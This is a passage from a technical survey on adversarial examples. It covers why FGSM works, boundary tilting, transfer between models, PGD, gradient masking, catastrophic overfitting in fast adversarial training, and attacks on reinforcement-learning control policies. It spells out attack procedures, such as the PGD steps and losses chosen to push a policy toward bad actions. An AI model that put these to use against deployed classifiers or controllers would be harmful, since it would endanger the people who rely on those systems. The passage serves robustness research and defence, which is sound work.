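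The L1 norm of the input gradient provably grows with √n, where n is the number of input dimensions, at the start of training in a wide class of fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. To test whether training removes this dependence, researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a network at each size. The gradient norm still grew in proportion to √n, and vulnerability grew with it, while accuracy on clean images did not depend on size.

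This result probably differs from the MNIST experiment because the classifiers spread their weight over the extra pixels differently, even though both experiments enlarged images without adding much information. If an image contains k copies of each pixel, a classifier can give each copy 1/k of the original weight, which leaves its output unchanged and makes it exactly as hard to fool as before. Regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, pushes a linear classifier towards this solution, but nothing in particular pushes a neural network that starts with weights of size 1/√n towards it. Consistent with this explanation, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that strong adversarial training weakened the effect of image size on vulnerability and eventually removed it, as if the network had first shrunk the images back to their original size. By that point, however, accuracy on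 clean images had begun to fall.

Enlarging small images is artificial, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead shrank high-resolution photographs of vegetable seeds and food, along with AI-generated pictures, to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. They trained 16 combinations of network and defence at each resolution and searched for the smallest perturbation that would fool each one. Networks generally became easier to fool as resolution rose. In one undefended classifier of seeds, the mean squared change needed for a 90% success rate fell tenfold between 64 and 400 pixels, so the typical change per pixel fell by a factor of about three. Growth with √n would have predicted a factor of about six. Their attack took many steps, so the result indicates how close the boundary is but does not establish that one step would reach it.

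### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin rejected the number of inputs as a sufficient cause and proposed another. Real data occupy only a small part of the input space and hardly vary in some directions. A classifier can depend heavily on those directions without affecting its accuracy on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can move an input along them.

Suppose a classifier's input has two features, where x₁ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and x₂ always lies between −0.001 and 0.001. One classifier uses the score x₁, and another uses x₁ + 100x₂. In ordinary data the second term never exceeds 0.1 in size, so both classify everything correctly. Fooling the first takes an ε just above 1. The second has weights with an L1 norm of 101, so an ε of about 0.01 is enough. Its tilted boundary passes very close to the data along x₂.

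Tanay and Griffin calculated that such tilting can have little effect on accuracy. If the data's variance in one direction is a millionth of its variance in another, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of normally distributed data.

They also found tilting in trained classifiers. Using the 3s and 7s, they varied the strength of regularisation and measured the angle between the learned weights and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7. With strong regularisation the angle was about 4 degrees, and fooling the classifier took a large perturbation with a recognisable shape. With weak regularisation the angle rose to about 83 degrees. The classifier overfitted, fitting peculiarities of its training images that did not help with new ones, and the perturbations that fooled it became smaller and looked like noise. An intermediate setting gave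 the best accuracy on new digits.

Whitening, a common preprocessing step, can make tilting worse. It rescales the data so that every direction has equal variance, which magnifies the directions that originally varied least. A classifier trained on whitened digits had an error rate of 1.5%, yet a perturbation of around 10⁻¹⁸ changed its output. This was partly because rounding errors had created tiny variances in directions that should have had none.

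Unlike the dimension argument, boundary tilting explains why a classifier can be both accurate and fragile. The evidence for it comes from linear classifiers. Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks are affected by a nonlinear version caused by overfitting, but they did not test this, and they acknowledged that nobody knew how to regularise deep networks effectively. Their account is also compatible with FGSM. The tilted classifier in the two-feature example is linear, so the sign of the gradient gives the worst perturbation exactly.

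### How linear is a network along the step?

FGSM relies on the gradient at the starting point remaining useful over the whole step. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested this directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A ReLU unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged, so a network of such units is piecewise linear. Their algorithm follows a straight line through input space and finds every point where the line enters a new linear piece.

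They applied it to lines joining images to FGSM versions that the network classified differently. The lines crossed many pieces, so the network was not exactly linear over the step. They also tended to cross more pieces than lines in random directions did. In one set of results for normally trained networks, the median FGSM line crossed 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as a random line, although about a quarter of the FGSM lines crossed no more than their random counterparts.

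Even if the line crosses many pieces, the network could be nearly linear along it if the pieces have similar slopes. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line, and found an average error of more than 250%. They also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces over the same distance. The more robust networks were thus more linear, which counts against the view that networks are vulnerable because they are "too linear".

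The results refute the assumption that an image and its adversarial version lie on one linear piece, and cast serious doubt on the weaker assumption that the gradient stays roughly constant. But FGSM had succeeded on every line in the comparison, so it can evidently work even when the gradient changes.

One reason is that FGSM can work even when its prediction of the loss is inaccurate. The actual change in the loss is the average slope along δ multiplied by the length of δ. The gradient can change a great deal in other directions without affecting this average. The average slope can also be much smaller than the initial one. In the 224 by 224 example, the initial slope predicts a movement of 5.9 in the output, so if the correct label leads by 2, the attack still succeeds when the average slope is only 34% of the initial slope. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly wrote that the perturbation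 only has to have a positive dot product with the gradient, provided ε is large enough.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found more support for the linear approximation. They trained many CIFAR-10 networks with different methods and strengths of regularisation, then attacked them with steps of up to 0.5% of the pixel range. The average size of the input gradient predicted a network's vulnerability almost perfectly, whatever the training method, even though the attack took several steps. So the gradient at the starting image can predict a network's overall vulnerability well, even if it describes the path of an individual attack badly.

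### Proofs for random networks

For networks with random weights, mathematicians have proved that one step is enough. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied networks with d inputs, one hidden layer and a single output whose sign gives the class. They scaled the input to have length √d. The argument for smooth units depends on three quantities:

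1. The output is typically about 1 in size, whatever the value of d.
2. The length of the input gradient is also about 1.
3. The curvature, which determines how fast the gradient changes, is at most about 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Because the curvature is so small, the gradient stays almost constant over any distance much shorter than √d, so the network is practically linear within that distance. The output and the slope both have size 1, so a step of roughly constant length, whatever the value of d, changes the output's sign. The input has length √d, which makes the step about √d times shorter than the input. For an image with 150,528 inputs, the step is about a quarter of one per cent of the image's length.

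The theorem concerns a step along the gradient, but FGSM steps along the gradient's sign. Because the gradient's entries are distributed roughly like Gaussian noise here, a sign step changes the output by about 80% as much as a gradient step of the same length, and a slightly longer step makes up the difference.

Bubeck and colleagues also proved a version for ReLU networks, where the gradient changes abruptly between pieces but the total change over the step remains small. In their experiments on networks with one hidden layer, one step changed the class of every sample once the network had more than 50 inputs and more than 50 hidden units. Deeper networks, with up to six hidden layers, needed more of both.

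Other researchers have extended the result. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a suitable step changes the sign of a random two-layer network's output, and that the step's size relative to the input shrinks toward zero as the number of inputs grows. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove that one gradient step also suffices for random convolutional networks, the type most relevant to images. Their theorem covers networks with a fixed number of layers and smooth units, which excludes ReLU. The perturbation is again smaller than the input by a factor of about √d. They note that this is essentially the best possible, since even a random linear classifier requires a perturbation of that size.

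Bubeck and colleagues call their theorems a theoretical confirmation of the linear explanation. The theorems confirm that one step can fool an untrained network because the network is nearly linear at the relevant scale. But classifiers used in practice are trained, and Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements suggest that training makes networks considerably less linear around real images.

### Newer explanations

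Researchers still disagree about the underlying cause. One family of theories is based on high-dimensional geometry. If each class were spread fairly evenly through a space with many dimensions, almost every point would lie close to the edge of its class's region, whatever the classifier. To check whether real images meet this condition, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the volume of a box around each class at several low resolutions. The volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels rose, so real classes are far too concentrated for the theorems behind these theories to apply. With the measured volumes, one theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example was below zero, which guarantees nothing. The researchers conclude that the number of inputs matters in practice, but leave open whether the data or the networks are responsible.

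Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, attribute the vulnerability to the networks. They generated images by adjusting random noise until a network confidently assigned it to a given class, then estimated how many independent directions these images vary in. For ImageNet classes in a standard network, they found over 130,000 of a possible 150,528 directions, compared with about 20 for natural photographs of one class. A region that extends in so many directions passes close to every image, including images of other classes. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust, as the theory predicts, but this correlation does not establish causation.

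Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a different mechanism. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has units, so features share units and interfere with one another. A small change to the input could exploit this interference. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and training for robustness changed superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they demonstrated only the second effect. They also note that there is no consensus on the fundamental mechanism.

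These newer theories mostly concern why a boundary lies close to an ordinary image. They are compatible with FGSM's success but do not predict it, because a nearby boundary could still lie in a direction that the initial gradient does not indicate. Explaining why a single gradient step crosses the boundary still seems to require some version of the linear argument.

### Why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers

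Goodfellow and colleagues gave the usual explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between models. First, adversarial examples occupy broad regions, so a second model's boundary does not have to be in exactly the same place. When the researchers increased ε along a single FGSM direction, the wrong labels remained stable over a wide range of values. Second, models trained for the same task learn similar weights, because good weights for one sample of the data are also good for another. Their gradients therefore point in similar directions.

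If the second part is right, different models should make the same mistakes. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits with a maxout network and gave those that fooled it to a softmax classifier and an RBF network. The softmax classifier chose the same wrong label as the maxout network for 54.6% of them, and the RBF network did so for 16.0%. Much of that difference arose because the RBF network misclassified fewer of the digits. Counting only the digits each model got wrong, the softmax classifier agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%. Random guessing among the nine wrong labels would give about 11%.

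The high agreement between the maxout network and a linear classifier supports the idea that both learned nearly the same linear function. The agreement with the RBF network is harder to attribute to linearity alone. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that the RBF network has a strong linear component, but some digits may resemble a particular wrong digit to any reasonable classifier. They accept that their hypothesis does not explain every shared mistake.

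Transfer also limits how much protection combining models provides. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and combined them into one classifier. The combined classifier misclassified 91.1% of FGSM examples designed against all twelve networks and 87.9% of those designed against just one, so access to one network was almost as useful to an attacker as access to all twelve.

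Those twelve networks learned from the same images. Transfer was much weaker between the two networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on separate halves of MNIST. This fits boundary tilting fairly well, because overfitting different images should tilt the boundary differently. The comparison is not clean, since the FGSM perturbations were also several times larger, and larger perturbations transfer more easily.

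## What epsilon controls, and when a single step falls short

Raising ε usually makes an attack stronger, but in FGSM it both widens the range in which each feature may move and lengthens the step, because FGSM moves every feature with a nonzero gradient by exactly ε. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) points out that the attack therefore leaves most of the permitted region unexplored.

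An ideal attacker never does worse with a larger budget, since every perturbation within ε = 4 is also within ε = 8. With FGSM, however, a step of 8 can fail on an image where a step of 4 would have fooled the model.

### The same number on different scales

ε is measured in whatever units the model's inputs use, so two values are comparable only after conversion to a common scale. The usual reference for images is the 8-bit step, 1/255 of the pixel range.

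| Experiment | Scale of the inputs | ε | In 8-bit steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda image, 2014 | GoogLeNet's internal scale | 0.007 | about 1 |
| MNIST, 2014 | 0 to 1 | 0.25 | about 64 |
| CIFAR-10, 2014 | preprocessed, standard deviation about 0.5 | 0.1 | no direct equivalent |
| ImageNet, 2016 | 0 to 255 | 2 to 32 | 2 to 32 |
| CIFAR-10, usual setting today | 0 to 1 | 8/255, or 0.031 | 8 |

The first three rows come from Goodfellow and colleagues. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest step in pixel value would be 0.0039, so their figure of 0.007 suggests that GoogLeNet's inputs cover a range nearly twice as wide. The CIFAR-10 value of 0.1 and today's 0.031 are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly, even though the first number is about three times as large.

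It is easy to apply ε on the wrong scale. If a program divides every pixel value by a standard deviation of 0.25 before passing it to the network, a limit of 8/255 on the original pixels becomes about 0.125 on the rescaled ones. An experimenter who applies 8/255 (about 0.031) to the rescaled values is testing a limit of only 2/255 on the original pixels, and the network will look more robust than it is. Images need only one conversion factor per colour channel, but a vector of different sensor readings may need a separate ε for each feature.

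### Why a small epsilon stood for an invisible change

Goodfellow and colleagues' argument from 8-bit precision covers changes of up to about one pixel level, or 1/255. A limit of 8/255 is eight times larger and needs a different justification, that people barely notice the change. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin and colleagues kept ε at or below 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale in most of their tests, because people see such changes as slight noise, if at all. At ε = 128, people could no longer recognise the images.

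A limit on the largest pixel change is only a rough guide to what people see. Noise of eight intensity levels is easier to see in a clear sky than in grass. Moving a photograph of a fence sideways by one pixel can change some values by more than 100 levels without anyone noticing. Visibility also depends on the attack method. At ε = 32, Kurakin and colleagues found that attacks taking many small steps produced finer perturbations than FGSM, partly because they did not always push pixels to the limit.

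The right limit also depends on what distinguishes the classes, which is why MNIST can tolerate such a large one. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested networks on PathMNIST, a collection of small medical images, and note that its classes are closer together than CIFAR-10's and differ in finer textures. The same limit of 8/255 is therefore a harder test on PathMNIST, and it may erase more of the information that identifies the class.

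### Success levels off as epsilon grows

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues report that FGSM caused error rates of about 63–69% on ImageNet for ε between 2 and 32, on the 0–255 scale. The error rates in their detailed results for one Inception v3 network are slightly lower, perhaps because they evaluated it partway through training. The table gives the percentage of validation images that ordinary Inception v3 networks misclassified under four attacks. The FGSM row comes from a separate training run.

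| Attack | No attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 23.2 | 59.3 | 61.0 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| One step towards the least likely label | 21.6 | 69.2 | 72.8 | 72.8 | 70.5 |
| Many small steps away from the true label | 21.7 | 68.6 | 71.9 | 73.6 | 74.1 |
| Many small steps towards the least likely label | 21.7 | 76.7 | 94.5 | 98.2 | 99.3 |

FGSM already causes most of its errors at ε = 2, and raising ε to 16 adds only four percentage points to the error rate. The single step towards the least likely label succeeds less often at ε = 16 than at ε = 8. The 2.3-point difference is too large to be chance in a test of 50,000 images, so for some images the longer step must have gone past a point where the attack would have worked.

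The last row shows that FGSM often fails even when the budget is large enough. At ε = 16, nearly every image has an adversarial example within the limit, but FGSM fails to find one for more than a third of these images. Kurakin and colleagues' physical-world paper extends the FGSM curve to larger values. Accuracy stays roughly level until ε = 32, then falls almost to zero at 128. This drop is a poor measure of vulnerability because perturbations that large destroy the image's content.

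### Stepping over the peak

FGSM uses only the slope at the starting point, so it cannot detect that the loss peaks and falls again before the end of the step. Take a classifier with two classes and a single input feature, with ε = 1. Suppose that raising the feature by δ, for δ between 0 and 1, gives a loss for the correct label of

J(δ) = 0.6 + 2δ − 2.5δ²

and that lowering the feature only reduces the loss. The slope at δ = 0 is 2, which is positive, so FGSM raises the feature by the full 1.0. The probability of the correct label is e⁻ᴶ, and the classifier is right whenever this exceeds 0.5.

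| δ | Loss | Probability of the correct label | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.55 | right |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.41 | wrong |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.37 | wrong |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.41 | wrong |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.55 | right |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | right |

Any change between about 0.05 and 0.75 fools this classifier. FGSM with ε = 0.4 would succeed, but FGSM with ε = 1 would leave the classifier more confident in the right answer than before the attack.

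An attacker could do better by measuring the slope twice. Teymourian and colleagues derive a formula for the best step length along FGSM's direction when the loss is quadratic. Let s be the sign of the gradient g, and let g′ be the gradient after a short trial step of length α₀ along s. The loss peaks at a step length of

α* = α₀ / (1 − s·g′/‖g‖₁)

where s·g′/‖g‖₁ is the slope after the trial step as a fraction of the original slope. In the example, a trial step of 0.1 reduces the slope from 2 to 1.5. The fraction is 0.75, and the formula gives 0.1/0.25 = 0.4, which is exactly where the loss peaks. If the slope has not fallen at all, there is no sign of a peak ahead, and the attacker should take the longest permitted step.

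### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a more general solution. It takes many short sign steps and computes a new gradient before each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) established it as the main test of robustness, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. Under an L-infinity limit, it works as follows:

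1. Choose a random starting perturbation, drawing each δᵢ evenly from the range −ε to ε.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point, x + δ.
3. Add α · sign(g) to δ, where the step size α is smaller than ε.
4. Clip every δᵢ to the range −ε to ε, and clip every pixel of x + δ to its valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. If time permits, start again from other random points and keep the perturbation with the highest loss.

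The "projection" in the name is step 4, which returns δ to the nearest permitted point. For an L-infinity limit, this is the same operation as the clipping in Kurakin and colleagues' earlier "basic iterative method", although *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts the two. The methods differ in their starting point, which in the earlier method is the original image. The permitted region must stay centred on the original image. The formula printed by You and Lee centres it on the latest perturbed image, which, taken literally, would let the total change exceed ε.

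In the one-feature example, PGD with α = 0.25, starting from δ = 0, moves to 0.25 and then to 0.5. The slope at 0.5 is negative, so the next step goes back to 0.25, and the attack keeps alternating between the two points. The loss is 0.94 at one and 0.98 at the other. The attack never lands exactly on the peak, but both points cause a misclassification.

Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass, so ten-step PGD (PGD-10) needs about ten times as much computation as FGSM. But PGD can follow a curved loss, stop short of the limit and, with random starts, escape misleading gradients at the original image.

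No finite number of steps guarantees that PGD has found the worst perturbation. To see how much it might miss, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several images until the loss stopped rising. The final losses were all similar. This suggests that other gradient-based attacks would also have difficulty finding much higher losses, though one could still exist in a small region that gradients rarely lead to.

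FGSM can be a better attack than a many-step method when the attacker lacks the target's weights. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues made adversarial examples at ε = 16 on one ImageNet network and tested those that fooled it on another. Between 47% and 59% of the FGSM examples also fooled the second network, compared with 9–15% for the many-step attack towards the least likely label. They suggest that many-step attacks may fit the details of one network too closely. PGD is therefore still the better test of robustness when the model is known.

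### Resisting FGSM without becoming robust

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines gradient masking as a condition in which a network's gradients don't help find adversarial examples. The saturated networks that Brendel and Bethge examined are an extreme case, because most of their gradients were exactly zero. Masking can also occur when gradients are of ordinary size but point in an unhelpful direction.

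Training on FGSM examples can produce this kind of masking. The training loss measures how well the network classifies images after an FGSM step. The network can lower this loss by moving its decision boundary further from the images, which is what the experimenter wants. It can also do so by developing small, sharp curves in the loss surface near each image. These make the linear approximation misleading, so the gradient at the image no longer leads to the boundary. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that training on single-step attacks can converge to this second solution.

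Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on ImageNet images perturbed by a single step towards the least likely label. Under that attack, the network classified about 74% of images correctly at every ε from 2 to 16, close to its 77.6% on clean images. Under the many-step version, its accuracy fell to 29.1% at ε = 2 and 1.5% at ε = 16. A network without this training scored 23.3% and 0.7% in the same many-step tests, so the training gave almost no protection against the stronger attack.

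*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) compares FGSM and PGD over the course of single-step adversarial training. Early on, both attacks raise the loss by similar amounts. Later, the loss surface becomes sharply curved near the images, and PGD raises the loss far more than FGSM. When the network trains on PGD examples instead, the two attacks' effects on the loss stay similar throughout. Comparing the attacks is a simple check for any network, including a controller trained on FGSM examples.

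One remedy Wiyatno and colleagues describe is to include training examples made on other networks. The network being trained cannot weaken those examples by distorting its own gradient.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists several warning signs of masking. One is a single-step attack that beats a many-step attack, since the many-step attack probably got stuck. Another is a black-box attack that beats a white-box attack, even though the white-box attacker knows strictly more. Masking is also likely if random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, or if an attack with no limit on δ fails on some inputs.

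A network can show none of these signs and still not be robust. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) examines a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of them. The defence still failed against an attack that accounts for the noise when estimating the gradient, so most of its apparent robustness had come from masking.

### Label leaking

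A related failure is label leaking, which makes a network trained on FGSM examples seem more accurate under attack. Kurakin and colleagues think the network recovers the true label from the perturbation. They found that the effect also vanished under many-step attacks, whose perturbations are more varied. It was much weaker on MNIST. Even at ε = 0.3, where the effect was strongest, a network trained on FGSM examples recovered the label this way for only 79 of 10,000 digits, and it still made more errors on attacked digits than on clean ones.

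*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes part of this explanation, because its networks classified attacked images better than clean ones even when the attack did not use the true labels. It proposes that the effect is a natural result of training on single-step attacks. After such training, the gradient at a clean image and the gradient at its FGSM version became slightly negatively correlated for some small values of ε. This would be expected if the step had gone over a peak in the loss, as in the one-feature example. The attacked image would then have a low loss, and accuracy could rise without the network inferring the label from the perturbation.

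Both mechanisms could operate together. In either case, high accuracy under FGSM would be a symptom of a defective test.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and Rice (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, identified a more abrupt failure called catastrophic overfitting. A network training on FGSM examples at first becomes fairly robust to PGD, then quickly loses nearly all of that robustness. It still resists FGSM, so the failure isn't apparent during training.

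*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports the collapse in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 using plain FGSM with ε = 8/255. In a single epoch, or pass through the training images, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5%, though the network still resisted the FGSM attack used in training.

Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights much more often. The sharpest part of the fall lasted only 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. In one run, Pan compared the network before and after the 100 batches in which most of the damage occurred:

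| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. After the collapse, the similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions was about 0. It had begun to fall 200–300 batches before robustness did, but measurements taken once per epoch missed the early drop. Clean accuracy also rose, so anyone watching only clean accuracy and performance against the training attack would conclude that the network was improving.

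A weak version of PGD also missed the collapse. Under three steps of 2/255 each, the network's measured accuracy rose to 86%, even though PGD-10 defeated it. Three steps can move a pixel by at most 6/255 from its starting value, and each step may follow a misleading gradient. A report that a model resists "PGD" is therefore of little use unless it gives the number and size of the steps.

Pan found that, among the vulnerable images, those the network had classified by the narrowest margins tended to fail first. The images failed in a similar order on a second, independently trained network, although the correlation was only moderate, at 0.48.

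Starting FGSM from a random perturbation can delay the collapse. Wong and Rice used random starts to train a CIFAR-10 network in six minutes, and it reached 45% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that longer training with random starts still collapsed after about 15,000 batches. FGSM training without random starts remained robust if the experimenters switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. This suggests that random starts help mainly by letting the network recover from small collapses, without removing their cause.

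### Competing explanations for the collapse

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the collapse. Teymourian and colleagues attribute it to the fixed step length. If every training example lies exactly ε away from a clean image in each feature, the network can learn to classify those points correctly while neglecting the region in between. They call this "epsilon overfitting". One of their collapsed networks, trained at 8/255, resisted FGSM at 6/255 but failed at 2/255, so the overshoot in the one-feature example also occurs in a real network. Kurakin and colleagues had seen a milder version on ImageNet in 2016, when networks trained at a single ε became robust only at that value, so they drew a different ε for each training image.

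Teymourian and colleagues' training method, SORA, adjusts the step length with the formula for α* and then varies it at random for each pixel value. On PathMNIST, the full method reached 45.6% accuracy under PGD-10. Accuracy fell to 17.2% without the adjusted step length, but only to 45.4% without the random variation. These results support the idea that step length matters, but give much less support to the claim that variety in the perturbations matters in itself.

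Pan compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights from earlier in training, which was still robust, and tested points on the straight line between them. Along this line, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69–77%. Training follows the slope of the loss, so on such a flat path almost nothing pushes the weights back toward the robust average.

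This explains well why a collapsed network does not recover, but less well why the weights drift towards collapse. Pan's mathematical argument assumes that the drift has no consistent direction, but Pan acknowledges that it does have one under plain FGSM training, and that the weights' average eventually drifts too. Resetting the weights to their average rescued a modified training method but not plain FGSM training.

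*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone trains a network to give a particular answer whenever a hidden pattern is present. The paper proposes that FGSM perturbations contain a faint pattern for each class, and that the network learns to rely on these patterns. Kurakin and colleagues explain label leaking similarly.

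To test the idea, Zhao and colleagues penalised perturbations that resembled the average perturbation for their class. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, using FGSM with random starts. The final network scored 76.6% under FGSM and 0% under PGD-10 without the penalty, but 44.2% and 34.0% with it, and the penalised network did not collapse. The penalty clearly works, but it also makes the perturbations more varied, which could help for other reasons. In the collapsed network, the perturbations of different classes overlapped almost completely, so any class pattern must have been weak, as Zhao and colleagues accept.

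The three explanations are compatible. A fixed step could give the network a shortcut, class patterns could be part of that shortcut, and a flat training loss could keep the network from unlearning it. No experiment has yet separated their contributions.

### Where single-step training stands in 2026

The collapse is avoidable, and the best single-step training methods now match training on PGD examples. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods on three image collections, using the same network design for every method on each collection and no extra data. It measured robustness at an epsilon of 8/255 with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four strong attacks. Pan later added a method that resets the weights to their running average when robustness on held-out images drops. The table gives the percentage of attacked test images that each network classified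 correctly.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Training time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28 | 16.62 | 14.87 | 33 minutes |
| FGSM with random starts | 43.09 | 21.42 | 16.33 | 32 minutes |
| LIET, a single-step method | 49.99 | 26.64 | 19.88 | 43 minutes |
| Pan's single-step method with resets | 50.45 | 27.15 | 20.47 | 63 minutes |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49 | 26.90 | 19.77 | 117 minutes |

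LIET works by removing label information during training, so its success fits the view that leaked labels contribute to the collapse. Pan's method did not collapse in any of its four CIFAR-10 runs, but Pan calculates that the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%.

The plain FGSM figures look respectable because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best against PGD-10 on held-out images. For plain FGSM on CIFAR-10, that version is from before the collapse. An experimenter who used the final weights instead could get a network with almost no robustness.

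PGD can also overstate a network's robustness. One method in the benchmark scored 52.4% under PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 but 38.3% under AutoAttack. Even the best networks in the table misclassify about half of the attacked CIFAR-10 images.

Results on CIFAR-10 are also a poor guide to results on other data. N-FGSM, which adds stronger random noise before the FGSM step, scored 47.8% under AutoAttack in Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 test. When Teymourian and colleagues used it to train a network on PathMNIST at the same epsilon of 8/255, the score was 1.9%, compared with 35.5% for SORA.

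## Choosing a loss when the target is a control policy

A classifier's loss compares its output with the true label, but a policy has no true label. Reinforcement learning supplies only a reward, which may arrive long after the action that led to it, and an attacker usually cannot differentiate through the environment. An attacker using FGSM therefore needs a substitute loss that depends only on a single time step and on networks whose gradients the attacker can compute. The choice of loss determines the attack's goal, and with one natural choice, FGSM leaves the input unchanged.

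### The policy's own action as the label

Huang and colleagues use the policy's preferred action as the label, so raising the cross-entropy loss makes that action less likely. This does harm only if the preferred action was a good one.

A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates a Q-value for each action, meaning the total future reward to expect after taking it, and always picks the action with the highest one. Huang and colleagues apply a softmax to these Q-values, but only to compute the gradient. The network still acts on the highest Q-value during the game.

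Suppose a DQN playing Pong gives "up" a Q-value of 10, "stay" 9.5 and "down" 2. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.62, 0.38 and 0.0002. The table shows how strongly two losses push each Q-value, with positive numbers for an upward push.

| Loss | Up | Stay | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the preferred action less likely | −0.38 | 0.38 | 0.0002 |
| Make the worst action more likely | −0.62 | −0.38 | 1.00 |

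The first loss gives almost no weight to "down", the only action that would hurt the player much. If the attack succeeds, the policy will probably stay instead of moving up, which is worse by 0.5 according to the policy's own estimates.

The softmax also makes the attack depend on the scale of the rewards. If every reward were 100 times larger, the gap between the Q-values of "up" and "stay" would be 50. The probability of "up" would then round to 1, and the gradient could have the same numerical errors as in an overconfident classifier. Zhang and colleagues use a loss without this problem when they train DQNs to resist attacks. Their loss is the highest Q-value among the other actions minus the Q-value of the originally preferred action. Rescaling the rewards does not change the sign of its gradient.

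Even a successful change of action may have no effect. Kos and Song (2017) found in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* that Pong's six actions have only three distinct effects, so an attack can switch the policy to another action that moves the paddle identically. Korkmaz (2022) notes more generally in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* that a different action is not necessarily worse. Korkmaz therefore calls a direction highly sensitive only if small perturbations along it greatly reduce the total reward and random perturbations of the same size do not.

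### The worst action as the target

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues try to make the agent choose the action with the lowest Q-value. This targeted attack lowers the cross-entropy loss for that action, as in the second row of the table. They argue that reducing the probability of the best action, as Huang and colleagues do, does not necessarily make the worst action more likely.

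They prove that the perturbation that minimises their loss also maximises the worst action's probability. But a single gradient step may not find that perturbation, and the worst action may still not become the preferred one. In the Pong example, "down" has to gain 8 points on "up", whereas "stay" needs only 0.5. The targeted attack also lowers "stay", so it can fail where an untargeted attack would have changed the action. The ranking of actions also depends on the network's Q-values being nearly correct.

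Pattanaik and colleagues compared attacks on policies for two small control problems, balancing a pole on a moving cart (four input numbers) and driving an underpowered car up a hill (two). Their gradient attack reduced the reward more than Huang and colleagues' version of FGSM did, but the attacks differed in more than the loss. The new attack also used an L2 limit, tried several random step lengths, and kept the one whose resulting action had the lowest Q-value in the true state.

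That final check may have mattered more than the loss. A simpler attack that used no gradient, only several draws of random noise and the same check, also beat FGSM. A few random draws can cover the permitted region fairly well when there are only two or four inputs, but not when the input is an image.

### Lowering a learned value

Many controllers choose a quantity, such as a motor torque, instead of picking from a list. Such a policy has no finite list of actions to rank, so Pattanaik and colleagues use a critic, a second network that some algorithms train alongside the policy to estimate Q(s, a) for any state s and action a. The attacker looks for a false observation that leads the policy, π, to an action the critic rates badly:

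minimise Q(s, π(s + δ)) over δ

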